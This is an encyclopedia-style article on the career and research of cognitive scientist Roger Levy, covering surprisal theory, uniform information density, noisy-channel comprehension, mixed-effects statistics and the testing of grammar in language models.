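# Roger Levy: career and work in computational psycholinguistics

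## From mathematics and anthropology to a linguistics doctorate, 1991–2006

Roger Levy is a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how people understand, produce and learn language. He works in the computational branch of psycholinguistics, the experimental study of those abilities. This branch uses explicit computer models to state and test theories of how people process language. According to MIT's summary of his research, the common thread is the uncertainty people face when they must choose among unlimited possible signals and meanings with limited knowledge and mental resources.

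Levy earned a mathematics degree from the University of Arizona in 1996, spent a Fulbright year studying Chinese in Taipei and a year in biological anthropology at the University of Tokyo, and completed a doctorate in linguistics at Stanford in 2005 (Levy, 2024, *Curriculum Vitae*). He explained his reasons for this path in an interview with the linguist Chris Potts (2022, *Podcast episode*).

Levy majored in mathematics mainly because he liked the classes and could not decide on anything else. After three years at Arizona, he went to Singapore for a year and began to learn Mandarin. At the time he expected to do graduate work in population genetics, the mathematical study of how genes pass from organism to organism. He had read Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which introduced the "meme", a unit of cultural information that passes from person to person, and living in an unfamiliar culture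 made him wonder what memes were really like. He wanted to study people, and he worried that a career in evolutionary biology would mean years of working with bacteria or plants, because scientists can experiment on them more freely.

Some anthropologists at Stanford were already applying population genetics to human culture, so anthropology looked like the right compromise. In Tokyo, Levy divided his time between studying evolutionary anthropology under Kenichi Aoki and learning Japanese. He then began a doctorate in anthropology at Stanford, but by then he knew that language interested him most. In his first year he took Joan Bresnan's course on Lexical Functional Grammar, a formal theory of syntax, and John Rickford's on sociolinguistics, which relates variation in language to social life. The two courses convinced him to switch to linguistics. He finished a master's degree in anthropology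 in 2002, with a thesis on the evolution of inbreeding avoidance, and took his doctorate in linguistics.

### Probability in grammar

Levy took a course in statistical natural language processing from Christopher Manning, who had just arrived at Stanford. In this field, programs learn to analyze language from counts in a corpus, a large collection of naturally occurring text or speech. Engineers had used probabilities this way for years, and Manning (2003) argued in *Probabilistic Syntax* that they also belonged in a theory of grammar. He admitted that there was not yet a large, coherent body of work applying sophisticated probabilistic models to syntax.

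Levy told Potts that the argument at Stanford was over whether variation in usage is really probabilistic or only looks that way when viewed in too little detail. Suppose speakers leave out an optional word 60% of the time. A probabilistic grammar might contain that figure. But if closer study showed that they always omit the word before a pronoun and never before a full noun, the rule would be categorical, and the 60% would only reflect how often pronouns follow. Mathematically, the question is whether conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about a choice once its circumstances are known, falls to zero as linguists take more circumstances into account. If it does, the variation is not really probabilistic.

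Levy thinks the evidence shows that it falls but does not reach zero. He also thinks people in the field became interested in other things without ever settling the issue. Among his teachers, Bresnan went on to build probabilistic grammars, while Levy and Potts recall that Ivan Sag brought many new kinds of evidence into syntax without building such grammars.

Critics objected to the history as well as the theory. Yang (2008) rejected the charge that generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, had shut probability out. Chomsky's 1955 manuscript proposed sorting words into categories by the statistics of their contexts. Usage can also follow probabilistic patterns even if the grammar itself is categorical, a point that Futrell, Levy and Gibson (2020) concede in a footnote.

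### Why "salt and pepper"

Levy's first journal article, *The Chicken or the Egg?* (Benor and Levy, 2006), addressed a small part of this problem. Sarah Bunin Benor, a fellow graduate student, led the work. She and Levy studied what determines the order of a binomial, a phrase of the form "A and B" whose two words belong to the same category. Earlier studies had mostly examined frozen phrases such as "odds and ends". Benor and Levy wanted to include ordinary ones too, so they searched three corpora: Switchboard (spoken conversation), Brown (varied written English) and the *Wall Street Journal*. They chose 411 word pairs and collected every occurrence in either order, 692 in all.

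They then scored each pair on twenty constraints. Some concern meaning, such as putting the earlier event first, or the more powerful or more central item. Others concern rhythm, word frequency, vowels and consonants, and alphabetical order. Because judgments about meaning are subjective, each author made them separately before comparing. They disagreed on about a tenth of the corpus and settled most of those cases by discussion.

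When the factors conflicted, word order usually followed meaning. It followed rhythm instead in only 12 of the 77 occurrences where meaning and rhythm conflicted. When rhythm and frequency conflicted, the order followed rhythm somewhat more than half the time. The more frequent word came first in only 55% of the occurrences to which the frequency constraint applied, compared with 84% of frozen binomials in an earlier study. The vowel and consonant effects that linguists had long emphasized mostly did not appear.

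To combine the constraints, Benor and Levy compared three models. One was a strict ranking of constraints by hand, in the style of optimality theory, where a higher constraint defeats any number of lower ones. Another was a version of that theory in which the ranking itself varies at random. The third, logistic regression, adds up weights:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of the order "A and B", each β is the weight of a constraint, and each x is 1 if the constraint favors that order, −1 if it favors the reverse and 0 if it does not apply. Nearly all the relevant constraints favor "salt and pepper". Salt is the more common and the more central seasoning (weights 1.55 and 1.08). The shorter word comes first (0.42), the phrase does not end on a stressed syllable (0.44), and no two weak syllables fall together between the stresses (0.17). These weights sum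 to 3.66, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.97 before word frequency and the individual sounds are included. Benor and Levy warn that the exact weights are not very reliable, because they fitted so many constraints to so little data.

Logistic regression predicted 79.2% of the occurrences, against 74.5% for the variable ranking and 71.4% for the fixed one. When counted by word pairs instead, its lead over the fixed ranking almost vanished. These figures measure how well each model fits the corpus it came from, which is an easier test than predicting new phrases. The study does not settle the Stanford dispute. "Principal and interest" occurred five times and "interest and principal" twice, which looks like chance, but Benor and Levy attributed what remained unexplained to causes they could not track, such as earlier conversation, rhyme or the order in which the speaker thought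 of the words.

Copestake and Herbelot (2011) later published a detailed critique of the account in *Exciting and interesting*, a paper on how computers should generate such phrases. Levy returned to the question with experiments in which people chose between orders and read binomials at their own pace (Morgan and Levy, 2016). General constraints of the kind in the 2006 model influenced how people processed pairs they had never seen, but the processing of very common pairs depended mainly on how often people had met each order. So a speaker may say "salt and pepper" largely because other people use that order, even if the constraints help to explain how it became the usual one.

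### The dissertation

In *Probabilistic Models of Word Order and Syntactic Discontinuity*, Levy (2005) turned from the choice of word order to its effect on parsing, the process by which a person or a machine recovers the structure of a sentence from a string of words. One of his examples is "These are the children that the witch wanted to eat", which can mean either that the witch wanted to eat the children or that she wanted them to eat.

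Manning was the principal adviser and co-wrote the conference paper that became the third chapter. In the acknowledgements, Levy writes that Dan Jurafsky's pointed suggestions changed how he understood his own work and its place in the field. He credits Sag with insisting on clarity and accuracy, and Tom Wasow with open-mindedness and attentive reading.

The first chapter sets out the problem. The second is about human readers, and it depends on a language model, a system that assigns probabilities to words in context and so to whole strings of words. From such a model one can compute a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

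surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and the surprisals of successive words add up to the surprisal of the whole utterance. The logarithm matters because it makes differences between small probabilities easy to see. Probabilities of 1/1024 and 1/1,048,576 differ by less than a thousandth, but their surprisals differ by 10 bits. Levy told Potts that if people took one lesson from all his work, it should be to "think in log probabilities".

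John Hale had proposed in 2001 that surprisal predicts how hard a word is to process. Levy derived this in a new way. He assumed that a reader considers several analyses of a sentence at once, each with its own probability, and that effort arises when a new word changes those probabilities. The size of the change equals the word's surprisal. He tested the idea on published German experiments, and it developed into surprisal theory, the center of his work at San Diego.

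Chapters three and four are closer to engineering. In "A woman arrived who was wearing a hat", the word "arrived" separates "woman" from the clause that describes her. Standard parsers assumed that every phrase is an unbroken stretch of words. Levy suspected that broken phrases were more common in speech than in writing. He offered only informal evidence, a quick search that found 535 displaced clauses in Switchboard and 299 in the *Wall Street Journal*, out of roughly 30,000 relevant clauses in each.

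In the third chapter, Levy repairs the problem after parsing. An ordinary parser first builds a tree as if nothing were displaced, and a statistical classifier then adds the long-distance links. This worked without serious loss for English, where parsers were good, but much less well for German, where the first step made more mistakes. In the fourth chapter, he builds the broken phrases directly. This takes more computation, because the parser must track four edges for a phrase in two pieces and only two for an ordinary phrase. In one well-known grammar of this type, parsing time can grow with the sixth power of sentence length, so a sentence twice as long may take 64 times as long to parse. Levy argued that efficiency depends on the grammar reflecting that most gaps are short, which he achieved by modeling what a phrase contains separately from the order of its parts. A fifth chapter draws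 the results together.

### When speakers leave out "that"

If unexpected words are hard to process, a considerate or efficient speaker might choose wordings that reduce the difficulty. In *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction* (2007), Levy and T. Florian Jaeger, another of his fellow students from Stanford, proposed that speakers do this. Their hypothesis, uniform information density, holds that speakers choose wordings that spread information (that is, surprisal) evenly over an utterance.

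Levy and Jaeger gave two reasons why spreading information evenly might help. First, speech is a noisy channel with a limited capacity, and a steady rate just below the limit is the fastest one that avoids errors. Second, an even spread reduces total effort if difficulty rises faster than surprisal, say with its square. Two words of 5 bits each then have a total difficulty of 25 + 25 = 50, while words of 1 and 9 bits, with the same total information, have a difficulty of 1 + 81 = 82. If difficulty is proportional to surprisal, both pairs are equally difficult and this second argument fails. Levy and Jaeger noted that the point needed further evidence.

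Their test case was the optional "that" in phrases such as "the family (that) you cook for". Without "that", the word "you" both signals that a relative clause has begun and supplies the clause's first word, so its surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of these two events. If a relative clause has a probability of 1/8 at this point (3 bits), and "you" has a probability of 1/4 once the clause has begun (2 bits), then "you" carries 5 bits. If the speaker says "that", the listener already knows a clause has begun, and "you" carries only about 2 bits. The hypothesis therefore predicts that speakers use "that" more often where relative clauses are unexpected.

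Levy and Jaeger took 3,452 relative clauses from Switchboard. They estimated word probabilities from a copy of the corpus with every optional "that" removed, because simply counting word sequences in the original would have been circular: a word that usually follows "that" will look improbable without it. Speakers still used "that" more often where the next word would have been surprising. A second analysis estimated the probability of a relative clause from both the preceding words and the structure of the sentence so far. Predictability still helped explain the choice after controls for clause length, disfluency, speech rate and other known influences (χ² = 54.3, p < 0.0001). Earlier work had shown that people shorten predictable words and syllables. This was the first evidence that information density affects syntactic choice, though it could not show whether speakers were helping their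 listeners or themselves.

Later studies have supported the finding about "that". In 2010, Jaeger extended it to clauses such as "The boss complained (that) they were crazy", using about 8,000 examples. Hao and Kaiser (2025), in *Uniform Information Density and Syntactic Reduction*, repeated the test on 51,276 clauses from recorded video conversations and found the same relationship. Jaeger had estimated predictability from the main verb alone, and they found that much of this measure reflected the idiosyncrasies of particular verbs. Estimates from the neural language model GPT-2, which took the verb's context into account, explained further variation in speakers' choices.

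Uniform information density has a more mixed record as a general principle. Hao and Kaiser point to a 2018 study by Meilin Zhan and Levy of Mandarin classifiers, the words that link a number to a noun. Speakers may use a specific classifier or a general one, and their choices were better explained by a rival account in which wording depends on how readily the coming material is available to the speaker. Kuperman and colleagues found in 2007 that Dutch speakers lengthen certain linking sounds inside compounds when those sounds are more probable, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

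Part of the difficulty is that "uniform" can mean several things. As *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) points out, anyone who looks for the effect in a corpus must first decide how to measure it, and one influential approach measures it over whole documents, a much larger scale than a speaker's choice of a single word.

Levy took part in a broader re-examination, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021), which asked whether evenly spread information also matters to readers. Reading times were compatible with difficulty rising slightly faster than surprisal, as it must if evenness saves readers effort, but they were also broadly consistent with earlier results. Acceptability ratings gave clearer evidence, since people rated sentences lower when information was spread unevenly. This supports a preference for evenness more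 strongly than it supports the claim that evenness saves readers effort.

### Edinburgh

Levy did his part of the work with Jaeger during a 2005–2006 postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, funded by the UK's Economic and Social Research Council. His project there was "Syntax, Probability, Prediction, and Memory in Human Sentence Processing". Until then he had relied on corpora and other people's experiments. He told Potts that he learned to do experimental linguistics as a postdoc.

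He has since come to distrust either method alone. The constructions that matter to a theory are often rare in a corpus, and their possible causes are hard to separate. An experiment can separate the causes, but a single reading time is so noisy that participants must read many similar sentences, which is nothing like ordinary reading. When he and his student Thomas Clark later found a pattern in how Russian speakers form comparisons, Levy first tried to make it disappear by changing the analysis. The pattern remained, so they ran a controlled experiment, which gave much the same result. He continued combining the two methods at the University of California, San Diego, where he became an assistant professor of linguistics in 2006.

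## San Diego: predicting how people read, 2006–2016

Levy stayed at San Diego for ten years and became an associate professor in 2012. He founded a laboratory there that was, according to MIT's department page, the world's first Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory. Much of its work concerned reading, because researchers can measure how long a reader spends on each word and compare those times with a probabilistic model's predictions.

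Keith Rayner, a leading authority on eye movements in reading, worked with Levy and with Klinton Bicknell, who finished a doctorate under Levy in 2011. Bicknell built models in which the eyes move to identify words from imperfect visual input. According to Levy's curriculum vitae, his other doctoral students included Nathaniel Smith, who measured how reading time depends on predictability, and Bożena Pająk, who studied how people perceive the sounds of languages they did not grow up with. Gabriel Doyle worked with Levy and several engineers on matching images with text, and Emily Morgan ran the later experiments on binomials. Bicknell and Pająk both later joined the language-learning company Duolingo.

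Levy worked on discourse with Andrew Kehler, a linguist at San Diego. In 2011 Hannah Rohde, Levy and Kehler published experiments on fragments such as "detests the children of the musician who". A verb like "detests" makes people expect a reason, so they expect the clause starting with "who" to describe the children, who are the ones detested. Levy's other regular collaborators, Edward Gibson and Evelina Fedorenko, were at MIT. Gibson had proposed the main theory that competed with Levy's.

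### Difficulty as a change of belief

Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, linked surprisal to difficulty through the idea that the work of reading is ruling out analyses that the sentence so far has allowed. The best-known example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", which psycholinguists call a garden-path sentence. Readers take "raced" as the main verb until "fell" forces them to start again with "the horse that someone raced past the barn". Using a small grammar with probabilities estimated from newspaper text, Hale found that "fell" had a surprisal of 5.9 bits and that no earlier word had more than 1. The paper won a Test of Time Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026.

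Levy (2008), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, set out the proof behind his dissertation's argument that surprisal measures how far a word changes a reader's beliefs about the sentence. Each new word eliminates some of the possible analyses, and the reader scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they again sum to 1. Levy measured the size of this change as relative entropy:

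D(after ‖ before) = Σ P_after(T) × log₂ [P_after(T) / P_before(T)]

The sum runs over the analyses T that remain possible after the word. Suppose there are only two, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 before the word and 0.6 and 0.4 after it. Each probability has grown tenfold, so the relative entropy is 0.6 × log₂ 10 + 0.4 × log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The probability of the word was 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1, so its surprisal, −log₂ 0.1, is also 3.32 bits. The two quantities are equal however many analyses remain, because the word multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor, 1 / P(word).

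The proof addresses a reasonable doubt about why readers would spend effort guessing words they are about to see anyway. On Levy's account, readers who keep a ranked set of analyses already have expectations about the next word, so they don't need to guess. Surprisal measures the effort of updating that set.

The equivalence holds exactly only if the reader keeps track of every possible analysis, which no one could do by listing them. Levy replied that a few analyses usually hold most of the probability, so a reader who kept only those would come close. A reviewer pointed out that a large change in a set of probabilities need not take more work than a small one. Levy answered that the brain probably represents probabilities as levels of activation, and that larger physical changes probably take more work. The step from relative entropy to reading time depends on this plausible guess about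 the brain, though the proof does not.

Levy also pointed out what he called a causal bottleneck in surprisal theory, where grammar and meaning affect difficulty only through the probabilities they give to words. Two very different grammars that assign the same probabilities therefore make the same predictions about reading. This let Levy test the theory without first settling which grammar is right, though it also means that a successful prediction is weak evidence about the grammar in a reader's head.

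His strongest evidence came from German, where the verb often stands at the end of the clause. Gibson's dependency locality theory holds that a verb is harder to process when more words, and more distant ones, have to be connected to it. Lars Konieczny had tested this in 2000 with German sentences meaning "He escorted the delegate", "He escorted the delegate to the lectern" and "He escorted the delegate to the large lectern". In German, "escorted" comes last in all three. Readers spent 514 milliseconds on the verb in the shortest version, 477 in the middle one and 463 in the longest, the reverse of what Gibson's theory predicts. Using a parsed corpus, Levy calculated the verb's surprisal as 15.99, 15.41 and 15.35 bits, respectively. Surprisal falls because each phrase that has already appeared leaves one fewer that could come next, which makes the verb more likely.

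English relative clauses contradicted surprisal theory. In "the reporter who the photographer sent to the editor", the theory predicts difficulty at "the photographer", where the reader discovers that the clause has its own subject. But people read "the photographer" quickly and slow down at "sent", as Gibson's theory predicts. Levy reported this in the same paper and suggested that the memory demands of such long-distance links might add to the difficulty predicted by surprisal. In 2013 he and Frank Keller found effects of both expectation and memory in German. In main clauses, an extra phrase before the verb made the verb easier to read. In relative clauses, one extra phrase helped, but two made the verb harder. A review chapter by Levy (2013) still described the conflict between memory and expectation as unresolved.

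### The price of a bit

Surprisal theory predicts how much longer people take to read unexpected words. Under the theory, difficulty follows the logarithm of probability, so a fall in a word's probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 should slow a reader by the same amount as a fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. The cloze test, the usual way to measure predictability, cannot check this. People fill in the next word of a sentence, and the share who choose a given word is its estimated probability, but words with a probability below about 5% hardly ever appear in the answers.

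Many effects of grammar lie in that range. Levy, Fedorenko, Mara Breen and Gibson had shown in 2012 that people read "who" more slowly in "a performer bowed who had really impressed the audience" than in the more usual "a performer who had really impressed the audience bowed". Almost nobody guesses "who" as the next word in either sentence. If the theory is right, the difference between two tiny probabilities must be enough to slow people down.

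In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic* (2013), Smith and Levy therefore estimated word probabilities with a language model trained on the British National Corpus. The model predicted each word mainly from the two before it, and gave higher probability to words and phrases that had recently occurred. They compared its estimates with the eye movements of 10 people who had each read about 50,000 words of British newspapers, and with the reading times of 35 San Diego undergraduates who pressed a button to reveal each word of the passages they read. Their statistical method could fit a curve of almost any shape and controlled for word length and frequency.

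Reading time plotted against the logarithm of probability was close to a straight line across six orders of magnitude. Nine of the ten newspaper readers showed the pattern individually. In the eye-tracking data, the slowdown fell on the word itself and the next one. In the button-pressing data, it began one word later and lasted for three words, but the total was nearly the same. In Smith and Levy's graphs, the total slowdown for a one-in-a-million word is somewhat under 80 milliseconds. Such a word carries about 20 bits, so each bit adds a little less than 4 milliseconds.

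By this figure, the 0.64-bit difference in surprisal at the verb between Konieczny's shortest and longest German sentences should change reading time by two or three milliseconds. The measured difference was 51 milliseconds. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. A close match in size was not to be expected, however, because Levy's surprisals came from a simple grammar and a single example sentence, while the reading times were averages over many sentences.

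To explain why reading time would depend on the logarithm of a word's probability, Smith and Levy proposed that readers process a word in many small pieces, each of which takes longer the less predictable it is. The word's probability is the product of the pieces' probabilities, and its reading time is the sum of their times. A logarithm turns products into sums. Smith and Levy proved that, as the pieces become smaller, the total time approaches a logarithmic function of the word's probability, almost regardless of how time depends on probability for a single piece. Researchers cannot tell from reading times for whole words whether the pieces exist.

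Smith and Levy found no sign that difficulty rises faster than surprisal. This was a problem for Levy's earlier suggestion, made with Jaeger, that speakers spread information evenly because difficulty does rise faster.

Ten years later, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) extended the question beyond English in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*. They used eye-tracking data from 29 to 54 readers per language, who read translations of the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles. Adding surprisal improved predictions of reading time in all eleven languages. In most of them, predictions improved further with contextual entropy, the average surprisal a reader should expect before seeing the word. This suggests that readers partly set their pace in advance. Models that allowed a curved relationship between surprisal and reading time did no better than models with a straight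 line. The sample is broader than earlier ones, but seven of the eleven languages are Indo-European, so it does not fairly represent the world's languages.

The shape of the relationship has been in dispute since Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) reported that it is linear in probability itself. They propose that readers activate possible words in advance, each in proportion to its probability, and take less time to read a word that is already partly active. On this view, probabilities of one in a thousand and one in ten thousand have practically the same effect, since a reader gains almost nothing from preparing for either word. Their experiment used carefully matched sentences, which allow firmer conclusions about cause than ordinary text does. But such sentences, with probabilities from cloze tests, provide little evidence about very unlikely words, where the two theories disagree most.

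Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, combined six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points. They fitted several curves and tested each on data they had held back. The logarithmic curve did best overall, and with probabilities estimated by GPT-2 it also did better than the linear one on Brothers and Kuperberg's own data. With GPT-3, a much larger language model, difficulty seemed to rise faster than surprisal, but GPT-3 was also worse than GPT-2 at predicting reading times. Four of the five authors, including Levy, had worked on the 2021 study that found reading times compatible with a slightly faster rise, but the larger analysis gives that possibility little support.

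In 2026 Buggy and colleagues repeated Brothers and Kuperberg's experiment with eye tracking and found a logarithmic effect. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as a failed replication in its entry for the original study, *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*. The evidence for a logarithmic effect now comes from controlled sentences as well as ordinary text, and it looks strong.

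### Sentences that mislead the reader

Garden-path sentences are harder to explain. Hale and Levy both thought surprisal could account for them without a separate process of reanalysis. But if each bit of surprisal adds less than 4 milliseconds to reading time, the 5.9 bits that Hale calculated for "fell" should delay a reader by little more than 20 milliseconds. In fact, many English speakers stop at that word and decide that the sentence is ungrammatical.

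Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen made this comparison systematically in 2021. They used ordinary sentences to estimate how much each bit of surprisal slows reading, then used that estimate to predict the slowdown in three kinds of garden-path sentence. Surprisal correctly predicted that people would slow down, but the predicted delays were far too small and did not show which kind of sentence slowed readers most. Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a benchmark study with 2,000 participants, published in 2024.

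One possible defense is that language models are the wrong tool, because they are trained to predict words and people may be more sensitive to unexpected grammar than to unexpected vocabulary. Suhas Arehalli, once an undergraduate assistant in Levy's San Diego laboratory, tested this with Brian Dillon and Linzen in 2022 by giving grammatical surprises a separate weight. The predicted delays grew but were still much too small.

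Levy's own group found a similar shortfall. In 2021 Ethan Wilcox, Pranali Vani and Levy used a task in which people build a sentence by repeatedly choosing between the correct next word and a distractor. They compared response times with the probabilities from four language models across sixteen sets of sentences. Surprisal was usually higher where people were slower, but the models underestimated how much people slowed down at ungrammatical words.

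Levy's position has shifted accordingly. In 2008 he presented surprisal as the bottleneck through which grammar and meaning affect difficulty, while allowing that long-distance links might need a further explanation. Shain and colleagues, with Levy as senior author, say that their results do not require surprisal to be the only cause, and they list garden paths among the effects it may not explain. The weaker claim is sensible, because surprisal accounts well for the small variations in pace found in most reading, but something else seems to happen when a reader has to abandon an interpretation.

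*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes a more basic objection in its title, and the objection has some merit. Surprisal is a number calculated from a probability, and very different mental processes could produce the same number. In 2008, Levy considered this neutrality about mental processes a strength. It becomes a weakness when predictions fail, because the number alone does not show which process is missing.

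### Reading through noise

Surprisal theory, as Levy first stated it, assumes that readers know exactly which words they have already read. One of the awkward results in his 2008 paper made him doubt this. "The coach smiled at the player tossed the frisbee" is grammatical and means that the coach smiled at a player to whom someone had tossed a frisbee. Whitney Tabor and colleagues had found that people have more trouble with this sentence than with the same sentence using "thrown" instead of "tossed". Surprisal theory doesn't predict this difference, because "tossed" can be either a past tense or a participle and so should fit at least as many analyses as "thrown" does.

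Tabor proposed that readers briefly treat "the player tossed the frisbee" as a sentence of its own, even though the earlier words rule this out. Levy suggested instead that readers are not quite sure of the earlier words. A small change, such as "the player who tossed the frisbee", would make the sentence much more ordinary, and reading "tossed" might make the reader wonder whether the page actually said that.

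He developed this into an account of noisy-channel comprehension, in which people infer the intended sentence while allowing for errors in what they saw or heard. Levy (2018), in *Foundational architecture of human language comprehension, production, and acquisition*, a lecture to students at MIT, demonstrated the idea by saying "It's not easy to wreck a nice beach". A student heard "recognize speech", which sounds almost the same and is a far likelier thing for a language scientist to say. Bayes' rule describes the inference:

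P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(perceived | intended) × P(intended)

The first term on the right is the chance that the intended sentence would look or sound like what the person perceived. The second is how likely the sentence was in the first place. Suppose that "The coach smiled as the player tossed the frisbee" is 50 times as probable as the version with "at", and that a reader mistakes "as" for "at" once in 100 times. The odds in favor of "as" are then about 50 × 0.01, or 1 to 2, and the reader should give "as" a probability of about one third. Nobody is likely to mistake "as" for "toward". If that happened once in 100,000 times, the odds would be 1 to 2,000. (The figures are invented, but they show why the short word matters.)

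Levy, Bicknell, Timothy Slattery and Rayner tested this prediction with eye tracking in 2009. They compared "at" with "toward" in the frisbee sentence, and "tossed" with "thrown" after each. If readers doubt the earlier word, "tossed" should cause more trouble after "at" than after "toward", whereas it should cause equal trouble if they treat "the player tossed the frisbee" as a separate sentence. The experiment found more trouble after "at", where readers who reached "tossed" were more likely to look back and took longer to move on. "Thrown" served as a control for the ordinary differences between "at" and "toward", such as their length.

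The experiment became standard evidence that readers keep some uncertainty about words they have already passed. But in 2022 Michael Cutter, Ruth Filik and Kevin Paterson published a larger replication, with a preregistered analysis, and found evidence against the effect.

The wider theory has evidence beyond that one sentence. In 2013 Gibson, Leon Bergen and Steven Piantadosi asked people questions about implausible sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". People often answered as if the sentence had contained "to", and they were more willing to assume that a word had been left out than that one had been added. Bayes' rule predicts this if a speaker or listener can lose any word in a sentence but an added word has to be one particular word out of thousands. Levy later joined Gibson in similar research on Mandarin. Answers to such questions show what people conclude after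 reading a sentence. It is less certain than it seemed in 2009 that people already doubt earlier words while they are still reading.

### "Keep it maximal"

Most of this research depends on having many people read the same sentences, and Levy took an interest in how his field analyzed the results. In 2007 he and Marco Baroni founded R-LANG, a mailing list about the statistical analysis of language data. His most influential work on the subject was *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013), written with Dale Barr, Christoph Scheepers and Harry Tily.

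Repeated readings by one person are not independent pieces of evidence. Some people read slowly, and a statistical model can allow for this with a "random intercept", a separate baseline for each person. People also differ in how they respond to whatever the experiment changes. Suppose a change in wording slows half the population by 30 milliseconds and speeds up the other half by the same amount, so that it has no effect on average. A sample of 20 people might easily include 13 who slow down. If each of them reads dozens of sentences, a model with only random intercepts will treat their readings as hundreds of independent measurements of the effect, and the slowdown will look convincing even though there is no average effect. A "random slope" prevents this by letting the size of the effect vary from person to person. The same reasoning applies to sentences, since the effect is stronger in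 some than in others.

Barr and colleagues showed with simulated experiments that models without the necessary slopes produce far more false positives than the 5% that researchers expect. Their advice, "keep it maximal", was to include every random slope the experiment's design allows when testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. Smith and Levy followed this advice when checking their own results, letting each reader respond differently to predictability and giving each word in the text its own baseline. The effect of predictability remained clear, except on the current word in the button-pressing data, where they had seen little effect to begin with.

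The best-known reply came in 2017 from Hannes Matuschek, Reinhold Kliegl, Shravan Vasishth, Harald Baayen and Douglas Bates, who had written much of the software that psycholinguists use for these models. They argued that the maximal model can greatly reduce statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A small experiment may not provide enough data to estimate so many kinds of variation, and trying to do so makes every estimate less certain. In their simulations, keeping only the random effects that the data supported increased power without producing more false positives. Both sides agree that leaving out variation that exists is a mistake, but they disagree about whether a small experiment can reliably show which variation that is.

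## MIT: language models as evidence about human language, from 2016

Levy moved to MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2016 as an associate professor and became a full professor in 2021. He directs the Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory there. At San Diego he had used language models mainly to estimate how predictable words are. At MIT his group also began to study the models themselves. If a program that learns only from text picks up a rule of grammar, the text must contain enough evidence for that rule. Such findings bear on an old dispute about how much of grammar is innate. Levy discussed this area of research and his review *The Science of Language in the Era of Generative AI* in a 2025 episode of the Stanford Psychology Podcast, *The Science of Language in the Era of AI*.

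Much of the work has been collaborative. The computer science bibliography dblp lists more than 110 conference papers by Levy, many with students as first authors. Richard Futrell, who earned a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT, helped design the early tests of grammar and is now an associate professor at the University of California, Irvine. Ethan Wilcox worked with the laboratory as a doctoral student at Harvard and went on to Georgetown University. Jennifer Hu, who also studied how people infer unspoken meanings, went on to Johns Hopkins. Jon Gauthier studied how the brain recognizes spoken words, and Peng Qian tried building grammatical structure into language models. Meilin Zhan followed the work on Mandarin classifiers with studies of how Mandarin speakers interpret pronouns and implausible sentences.

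Among the postdocs, Noga Zaslavsky applied information theory to word meaning and later joined New York University. Yevgeni Berzak, who had moved to the Technion in Israel by 2022, recorded the eye movements of 365 people reading English. The readers were native speakers of English, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Portuguese or Spanish. Levy told Potts that eye movements alone predict a learner's proficiency in English reasonably well, and even weakly indicate the learner's native language.

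The laboratory also continued the San Diego research on noisy-channel comprehension. In 2023 Stephan Meylan, Levy and colleagues modeled how adults understand the garbled speech of young children. The models matched adults' interpretations only when the models included strong expectations about what a child was likely to want to say.

### Matched sentences

The group tests a model's grammar much as psycholinguists test people, by changing one thing in a sentence and measuring the effect. It measures the change in the model's probabilities, where a study of people might measure reading time.

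Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, explain the method with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The words before the verb are the same in both versions, so the sentence's topic and length cannot explain a difference in probability. The test is harder because the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb. A model that uses only the previous three words cannot pass, because "keys" is four words back. GPT-2 favored the correct verb in all but a few sentences of this kind, while people produce the correct one about 85% of the time.

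Levy's group applied the method to a more abstract pattern. In "I know what the dog devoured at the party", "what" is the object of "devoured" but comes at the front of the clause, leaving the usual place for an object empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. Because "devoured" normally needs an object, "at" should be surprising in "I know that the dog devoured at the party" but much less surprising when "what" replaces "that". Conversely, "the cake" is fine in "I know that the dog devoured the cake" but should be surprising when "what" replaces "that".

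Some parts of a sentence do not allow such a link. "I know what the dog barked while the guests devoured at the party" is ungrammatical, because "what" cannot fill a gap inside the clause beginning with "while". Linguists call these places islands. A model that has learned the constraint should gain almost nothing from "what" when the gap is inside one. These invented figures show the expected pattern:

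| Sentence | Surprisal of "at" after "that" | Surprisal of "at" after "what" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know … the dog devoured at the party | 7 bits | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| I know … the dog barked while the guests devoured at the party | 7 bits | 6.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

A model might produce the second row simply by losing track of "what" in any complicated sentence. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell tested this in 2019 with two recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The networks kept the link between filler and gap across several layers of ordinary embedded clauses. They also carried a different expectation, about the gender of a later pronoun, into islands, so islands specifically blocked the link between filler and gap. However, the networks did not learn the constraint on islands formed by a clause that serves as the subject of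 a sentence.

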